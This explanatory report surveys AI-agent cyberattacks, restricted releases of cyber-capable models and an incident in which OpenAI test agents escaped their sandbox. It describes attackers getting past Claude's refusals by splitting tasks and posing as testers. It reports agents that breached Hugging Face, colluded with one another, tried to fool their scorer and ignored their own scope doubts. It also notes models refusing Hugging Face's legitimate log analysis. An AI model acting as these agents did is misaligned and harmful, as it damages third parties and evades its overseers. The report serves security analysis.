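Some attackers already use AI agents for most of the work of an intrusion. In an espionage campaign in September 2025, people still chose the targets and approved the main steps. In November 2026, Google reported that it had found an attacker's system that could study a published fix, write an exploit and run it without anyone's approval. Outsiders can check little of what these systems achieved, and much of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI models, security services or both.

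### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected that intruders were using Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes this to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

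The operators built a framework that split each attack into small jobs, such as listing the services on a network or testing whether a password worked. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, but each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences. Once they gave Claude a target, it mapped the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities and wrote exploits. Inside a network, it tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the data it found by its value as intelligence. It mostly used ordinary open-source security tools.

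People made the most important decisions, approving the move from reconnaissance to a break-in, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pattern and speed of the requests, which reached several per second, far faster than a person could type. But it does not explain how it counted the work, and the number of actions doesn't show how much each one mattered. For example, an operator who picks a government agency as the next target makes one decision, and Claude may then make thousands of requests to carry it out.

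Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It frequently overstated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A program can easily test whether a password works, but judging whether a document is really secret is harder to automate.

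Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published little they could check. Its report names no victims. It also omits the technical traces that these reports often include, such as network addresses and samples of malicious files, which other companies could have compared with their own records. Anthropic says it notified the authorities and affected organisations, which could therefore confirm or dispute parts of its account.

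Anthropic had some reason not to invent the case, because its own product did the attackers' work. It also had a commercial reason to emphasise Claude's abilities, and the report recommends AI for defence. The only known harm is the few confirmed intrusions and the data taken in them. The eventual damage may have been greater, because Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams, and the company can see only what happens on Claude.

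### A zero-day that attackers may have found with AI

Three months after Anthropic's report, Google still said attackers were only beginning to show interest in building agents. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report by the company's threat intelligence group, describes a more serious case, the first zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers developed with AI.

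Several criminal groups planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems, but an attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google told the tool's developer about the flaw and believes this "may have prevented" the planned attack. Google reported no victims.

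Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit, though it does not think they used its own model, Gemini. The script contained long explanatory comments, a neat textbook layout and an invented severity score, all typical of language model output. The flaw was also a logic error, which models find more easily than fuzzers do. The developer had written an exception that contradicted the rule about the second check.

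The style of the script is good evidence that a model wrote it, but weaker evidence that a model discovered the flaw. A person could have found the exception by reading the code and then asked a chatbot to write the script. People also planned the attack, so this was not an agent attacking on its own, even if Google is right that a model discovered the flaw.

The same edition describes attackers who had begun to give models more freedom. A suspected Chinese group used two agent frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents chose between scanning tools and checked possible vulnerabilities with little supervision. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sent Gemini a description of what was on the screen and received instructions on where to tap. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY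 and found no apps containing the program in the Google app store.

### Thousands of stolen credentials in under six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker used AI agents to steal thousands of passwords and other login details in less than six hours. Google published the case on 8 September, after its Mandiant investigators traced the campaign to someone probably motivated by money. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems. The attacker then combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions into a framework that searched for weaknesses and collected login details.

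People therefore chose the goal and wrote the plan. The agents ran the scans, corrected errors and changed the network addresses they worked from. An ordinary script could also have scanned many systems in six hours, but it might have stopped at the first unexpected error until its author fixed it. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers considered the operation significant for its speed and independence, not its hacking techniques.

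Accounts differ on how the attack began. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says the agents also carried out the first break-in, which would make the operation more autonomous than SiliconANGLE describes. According to Techzine, the stolen credentials belonged to third parties, so the harm extended beyond the organisation whose cloud systems the attacker entered.

### Testing tools used in real intrusions

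Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Developers have published free agent frameworks that automate much of this work, and attackers now use them against organisations without permission. ARTEX, one of these frameworks, directs a group of agents that can scan a target, break in, gain further access and adapt when something fails, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. The frameworks mainly exploit simple vulnerabilities.

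Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. A separate campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, may also have involved AI. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that the security company GreyNoise studied that campaign.

| Framework or campaign | Reported activity | Who vouches for it | Evidence of AI use |
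|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | Attacks since at least August 2026 on finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors | FBI, Google | Attackers used the framework |
| CAIRN | Intrusion activity against the US aerospace sector | Google | Attackers used the framework |
| A customised version of PentAGI | Scans of many organisations in Asia from August to early October 2026 | Google | An attacker used the framework |
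| PaperCut campaign | Attacks on hundreds of organisations through two flaws, starting four days after disclosure | GreyNoise | AI "likely" helped to build exploits and choose targets |

Attacks with ARTEX are the best corroborated, because a government agency and a private company both reported them. Infosecurity Magazine adds that South Korean financial institutions were among the many victims. But the use of a framework like ARTEX does not show how much the agents did, because an operator can use it to scan a single server or to run most of an intrusion.

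The PaperCut campaign has the largest reported number of victims but the weakest evidence of AI use. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* reports as fact that the attackers used language models, while TechRadar calls it likely. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* says the evidence suggests only that they may have used AI tools. It would therefore be wrong to count all the affected organisations as victims of autonomous AI.

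### exploit_agent and the claim of a first autonomous attack

On 16 November 2026, Google published the next edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Its main finding concerned exploit_agent, a system that Google discovered on a server where an attacker kept tools and stolen data and which the attacker had left exposed to the internet.

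The system used several AI models, some from outside providers and some run locally. It continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after their developers published a fix, a technique called patch diffing. When a change suggested a vulnerability, the system wrote an exploit and attacked with it without waiting for a person. The operator's part was to set up the system and supply the access keys for the models.

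exploit_agent worked on flaws that developers had already fixed. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that these were n-days, so the case is not evidence that criminals have agents discovering zero-days by themselves. Google considers language models especially effective with n-days, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*.

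The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for later stages of an intrusion. Some scripts guessed passwords or explored internal networks. Others installed web shells (hidden programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely) or deleted those of rival attackers. Records on the server suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Google did not name the organisations the operator had compromised or say how many there were. It also did not establish that an exploit written by the system had led to any of the thefts. The operator might have obtained the data by guessing passwords, for example. One file on the server referred to an "exploit_agent pilot", so the operator may still have been testing the system.

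Google's researchers also found an analysis of Spectra, an add-on for websites built with WordPress. Cybersecurity360 notes that the analysis shows somebody was examining Spectra's code, but not that the system had successfully attacked sites that use it. Comments in Russian suggest that a Russian speaker developed or ran the system, though anyone can write or copy such comments. Google did not name a group or a state.

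Some press accounts claimed more than this evidence supports. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack without human involvement "at any stage of the intrusion", but the sentence it quotes from Google covers only the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. The scripts for later stages show what the operator could do after a break-in, but not whether an agent or a person ran them.

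Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age that this was the first attacker her team had identified using language models for every step from finding a vulnerability to exploiting it "to gain unauthorised access". Her statement suggests at least one successful break-in, but Google gave no example that outsiders could examine. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously said the system was set up to go from a fix to an "attempted break-in". The claim that this was a first also covers only malicious attackers, since OpenAI's own agents had broken into outside systems in July.

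Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge within three to six months, which implies that Google did not consider exploit_agent to be one. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published the same day, promotes a defence service that uses Gemini. This commercial interest is a reason to rely on what Google found on the server rather than on its announcement that the "era of autonomous attacks has arrived", though it doesn't make the discovery itself doubtful.

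### How much can be attributed to AI?

Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents, and Google's discovery of exploit_agent did not provide one. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That assumption would include criminals who only use a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email.

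Counts of known cases also do not show what share of intrusions involve AI working on its own. In September 2026, Anthropic published another report on the misuse of its models, and an online catalogue of malicious software lists 37 case labels for it. To calculate the share, researchers would need to know which cases involved a break-in, how much the AI did in each, and how many intrusions took place overall.

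The companies that run AI models can read an attacker's requests, which gives them the most direct view of what the AI did. But each company sees only its own models, and none sees the models that attackers run on private computers. Attackers also use other people's accounts, so their requests appear to come from legitimate customers. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant investigated several cases in 2026 in which intruders had used victims' paid access to AI models. The fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases.

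Investigators who examine a victim's computers see the damage more clearly, but they usually have to infer the use of AI from the attack's speed or the style of the code. Ordinary scripts can also be fast, and a person can polish code with a chatbot after doing the difficult work alone. A server like the one that held exploit_agent provides better evidence of the tools, but investigators depend on attackers leaving it open by mistake.

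A large number of AI-written exploits also does not mean that many attacks succeed. After PHP's developers fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online. Most did not work, and AI had probably generated them, according to Otto. Defenders still had to check which ones were dangerous.

Google's count of exploited zero-days averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026, then reached 22 in August. Wider use of AI could explain part of the increase, but one high month is weak evidence of a trend. Hultquist says most attackers are going after known, unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

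Agents' share of detected intrusions can be higher or lower than their true share, depending on how easily defenders notice them. Google found that today's agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traces. Suppose agents carried out 100 of 1,000 intrusions. If defenders noticed 60% of the agents' intrusions but only 30% of the others, they would find 60 and 270, and agents would appear responsible for 18% of intrusions instead of 10%. If agents later became so discreet that defenders noticed only 10% of their intrusions, their apparent share would fall below 4%, even though their true share was still 10%. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier, so the number of known cases could fall even while attackers use agents more often.

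## Does keeping the most capable models from the public reduce the danger?

Restricting the most capable models has given defenders a head start of several months, but it has not kept the public from getting the capability. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that did about as well as Mythos Preview in one test of exploit writing. How much such a head start helps depends on how much defenders fix in that time and which defenders get access.

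### Why defenders might go first

Finding a flaw and proving it is real takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix the flaw or exploit it. Lbath and colleagues rate four tasks, of which only patching is mainly defensive. A company therefore can't easily remove a model's ability to attack while keeping its ability to defend, but it can choose who uses the model first.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) why Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview. Their main worry was that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into a complete attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a web browser contains 20 flaws that only a model this strong can find. If its developers find and fix 15 before attackers get a similar model, the attackers have 5 left to find, though they can also attack older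 copies of the browser that nobody has updated.

A developer can widen a limited release later, but it can't take back published weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that controls access to its model can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, people can copy them to private computers and remove the safeguards, and the developer can't stop them.

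### Project Glasswing and the two versions of Claude

Anthropic's restricted programme, Project Glasswing, began on 7 April 2026. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

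In June, Anthropic added 150 organisations, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, to the original group of about 50, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access too.

The same month, Anthropic introduced one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, the public form, has classifiers that look for signs of cyber work, and when they find any, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without these safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 and modestly better than Mythos Preview.

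Since August, companies have also been able to have Mythos 5 scan their own code without using the model directly. They receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, which a person must approve, but they can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access because a malicious user can't steer the model. However, a list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, so the approach works only if customers scan their own code.

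On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single level of its verification programme for security professionals with three tiers. All of them now include Mythos models, and members of Project Glasswing move to the highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the terms as they stood in early December:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
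|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised break-in tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each application with the US government |

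Every applicant must pass an identity check. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to check for misuse. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and a security firm needs separate permission to use the models for its clients.

### What "High" and "Critical" mean at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in its models and the safeguards each threshold requires. In the April 2025 version, a model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger-scale cyberattacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases such a model.

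OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" if, given tools, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Such a model could cause serious harm before its release, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

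For example, an agent that could take over a typical company's network from start to finish might be rated High. An agent that could break into most major browsers and operating systems through flaws it discovered itself would be rated Critical.

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. Outsiders have to take much of such a rating on trust because, as Lbath and colleagues note, AI companies assess these thresholds mostly through their own internal tests.

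OpenAI had already restricted access to some models for security work. On 30 April it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026). In June it made a later version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

### GLM-5.3 reaches the public

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, but Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on longer and more varied tasks, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. The company also let it practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how AI agents built many of the training environments because Z.ai needed more than its developers could build. The extra training apparently improved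 the model's cyber skills substantially without a new base model.

Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by about two weeks to finish security checks and strengthen its safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It can enforce this restriction on its own service, but not on copies that people run themselves.

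Anthropic tested the published model, GLM-5.3, on ExploitBench, where a model must write a complete exploit for a known vulnerability in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). That difference could easily be due to chance. In a second test, GLM-5.3 took full control of what a program did next in 4 of 100 tasks. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed every time.

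Z.ai's own figures suggest a larger gap, though it compared GLM-5.3 with the newer Mythos 5. It reported ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. These percentages are so much higher than Anthropic's that the two companies presumably scored the test differently. In another test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. Mythos 5 therefore gained far more from the extra four hours. On CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming flaws, the two models were nearly equal, at 84.5% and 83.8%. Nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results when it announced them.

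Together, the tests suggest that GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits for known flaws, but not with Mythos 5, Anthropic's best model by then. Defenders with access to Mythos 5 kept some advantage.

GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got around them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models that had their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in this comparison, but SaferAI, an outside safety organisation, had found a similar contrast between earlier models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's attack tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't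 finish the cyber test.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AISI have estimated how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Lbath and colleagues made their own estimates from benchmark scores and documented results on real software, and they also cite an estimate by Epoch AI.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
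|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 with the best US models | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short cyber tasks | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models' cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Record scores on 12 security benchmarks since 2024 | About 8 months (range 5.4 to 10.0) |
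| Lbath and colleagues | First documented unattended discovery of flaws in real software | About 10 months, or 14 at expert precision |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. In AISI's tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind. The benchmark estimate of 8 months includes scores from 2024 and 2025, so it may overstate the current lag if open-weight models have been catching up.

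The length of the task matters too. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, but on the simulated network it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it was worse at planning over many steps. AISI also considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

The longest estimates, 10 and 14 months, are based on the record of real discoveries, so they include the time it takes someone to build a scaffold for a model, run it, have the findings confirmed and publish the results. Lbath and colleagues therefore treat these estimates as upper limits and think the models themselves spread faster.

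The next lag could differ from these figures. AISI warned in July that it could not tell from its result whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The following month, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

A lag in ability also differs from a lag in what attackers can use. When CAISI compared the US models with Kimi K3, another open-weight model, it turned off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public gets those models with the safeguards on. An attacker without vetted access who uses Fable 5 for cyber work gets roughly the performance of Opus 4.8, which is far weaker than Mythos Preview. For attackers and defenders who have not been vetted, GLM-5.3 may therefore be a better tool for writing exploits than Anthropic's public models.

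Open-weight models can also be cheaper. At list prices, a long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either of the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude.

### What defenders gained from the delay

Anthropic says participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Some outside evidence also suggests that large software makers found a larger number of serious flaws. Epoch AI found that high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May. But disclosures rose across most of the industry in 2026, and the disclosure records do not show which flaws Mythos Preview found.

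Finding a flaw early helps only if it is then fixed. Vendors typically take about four months to fix a flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which is roughly as long as the head start lasted. A flaw reported on the first day would probably be fixed just before the head start ended, but one reported two months later would probably still be unfixed when it ended. Companies that scan their own code can often move faster, so the delay probably helped them more than it helped volunteer projects that received reports in bulk. Lbath and colleagues advise anyone with early access to start with the code most exposed to attackers.

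Restricting Mythos alone may also have done little to limit what attackers could do, since researchers could already find many of the same flaws without it. The security company Aisle claimed in June that its own agents outperformed Mythos in several tests, Axios reported. But the public models of early 2026 were much weaker than Mythos at writing exploits.

A better test of the restriction would compare attacks before and after a similar model became public. If the restriction had been holding attackers back, attacks should have become faster or more frequent after GLM-5.3's release in late August. Lbath and colleagues' data on time to attack, taken from CISA's catalogue, can't show such a change because they cover only flaws disclosed up to mid-July. Attacks hadn't sped up by then, which could mean that the restriction worked or that attackers made little use of these tools for other reasons.

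In June, researchers told Axios that many AI-generated exploits and malicious programs used in real attacks were poor. One said that attackers' skill had not caught up with their ambition. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) also reports that criminals can now download an open-weight model and run it privately, so they no longer have to buy stolen access to a closed model or instructions for getting around its safeguards.

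### Defenders without access

When Project Glasswing began, its partners were mostly large companies and foundations. Volunteers who maintained small but widely used software could apply for access through a separate Anthropic programme for open-source maintainers, but had no guarantee of getting it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Security firms, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models.

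Z.ai argues, in support of its own product, that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams instead of controlled by a few companies. It has also promised to audit selected open-source projects. AISI warns about the risks of open-weight models but agrees that they have benefits. A hospital, for instance, can run one on its own computers without sending its code to an outside company, and the developer can't change or withdraw the model later.

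Access to closed models may also depend on politics. In June 2026, the US government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Anthropic later restored Fable models to its paid plans, but a team that had built its security checks around Fable 5 would have had to replace it at once, possibly with an open-weight model.

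Anthropic has since reduced some of the exclusion. Individual researchers and maintainers can apply for Defense Access and usually get an answer within two days. In August, Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, although credits don't provide the people needed to review the findings.

The remaining limits mainly affect work that looks like an attack. Independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access, the tier that covers writing exploits. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been a registered business for at least a year, have two testers with professional certificates, and show evidence of recent work. These rules keep out some impostors, but they also exclude skilled researchers who work alone.

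Safeguards also block legitimate work. A practitioner writing for AppSec Santa was blocked by Claude in the morning and approved through the verification programme that afternoon. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still meet refusals for permitted work. During an intrusion, a refusal could delay a team that needs to understand a malicious program quickly.

### Do identity checks keep attackers out?

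Lbath and colleagues found no measured effect of identity checks on misuse and grade the evidence for access controls as weak. The effect would be difficult to measure. If Anthropic detected fewer attackers after introducing the checks, the missing attackers might have given up, switched to GLM-5.3 or become better at hiding.

The checks should make some deceptions harder. The espionage group that used Claude in 2025 claimed to work for security firms. It would now need business records and other evidence to get past the safeguards with that claim. A state-backed group may be able to forge this evidence or set up a real company.

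Attackers can also take over the account of a customer who has passed the check. Anthropic therefore requires participants to secure their logins and to replace the keys that programs use to reach its models at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access bans long-lived keys and requires a login method that a fake website can't capture. These measures protect only Anthropic's service, and an attacker who fails the checks can still download GLM-5.3.

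## Why have AI agents broken into or damaged systems without permission?

AI agents have broken into systems that nobody had asked them to attack, usually while trying to finish a task. In the best-documented case, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had found a way out of the test environment. Many of their tasks were probably impossible, and OpenAI had trained the main model to keep trying.

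### A hacking test that reached Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure how well a model can write exploits. In each task, the agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a program to obtain a flag, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and on a research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work because they would have hidden the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

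From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. Some used a previously unknown flaw to leave the test environment. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated what the agents did. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model powered roughly 95% of these agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

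On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. The next day, agents used exposed credentials and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to start running commands on its servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of connected machines), according to OpenAI's August technical report. They ran code on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's databases and internal messaging platform. They also changed a private code repository, but the change never reached a product.

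Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July, according to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that most of their actions failed, but they made so many attempts that even a low success rate was enough. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets that other developers download.

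The agents also used other people's systems. They took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal and launched part of the attack from there. Modal says the agents did not compromise its own platform. At another company, they stored files in someone else's account, using credentials already exposed on the internet.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts exposed the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By 13 July it had locked the agents out. Three days later it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know which model was involved or who was running it. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but they blocked its requests because the logs were full of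 real attack commands. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. By then, OpenAI's agents were attacking OpenAI's own internal systems. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and credentials. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the test.

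The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

It could have intervened much earlier. The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* notes, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

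| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who later handle the July alert do not realise how significant this is |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
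| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that somebody has taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilds the service, blocks the flaw it knows about and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detects unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI stops the test and discovers the attack |

In early July, the responders repaired one service but did not ask why the agents had attacked it. The agents were back on the internet the day after testing resumed. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company has studied this incident closely, so that is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would detect an unfamiliar one.

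### The agents' motive

OpenAI says the attack was mainly cheating, in which agents searched Hugging Face for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues give a more specific explanation. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

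The agents already had the answers, known as flags, and carried out the attack to find out whether the test checked how they got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the attack did not improve their scores.

To compare the two motives, the investigators examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. They found that 97 were interested in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. The main motive was understanding the scoring for about 60% and finding solutions or past attempts for about 30%, but the two were often hard to tell apart, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail. They found that 21 agents also wanted to help the others. Some agents ran experiments that put their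 own task at risk because the results might be useful to the group.

The agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, show that many recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task. None of this suggests that they wanted to harm the company. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

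Such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part. Another wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when a different agent objected that this would be manipulation. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

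These figures are less certain than they look. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had too much material to read themselves, so they left most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents overlooked data and made other mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out that some of the agents' analysis was deceptive. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for the analysis.

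According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also asked the two organisations to investigate only the period around the attack. Most of what is known about the earlier warnings and the models' training therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

### What caused the attack

A badly configured test, unclear limits, excessive access and persistence towards a goal could each lead an agent to act without permission. In the Hugging Face case, the evidence supports three of these explanations, but there is little evidence that unclear limits were a cause.

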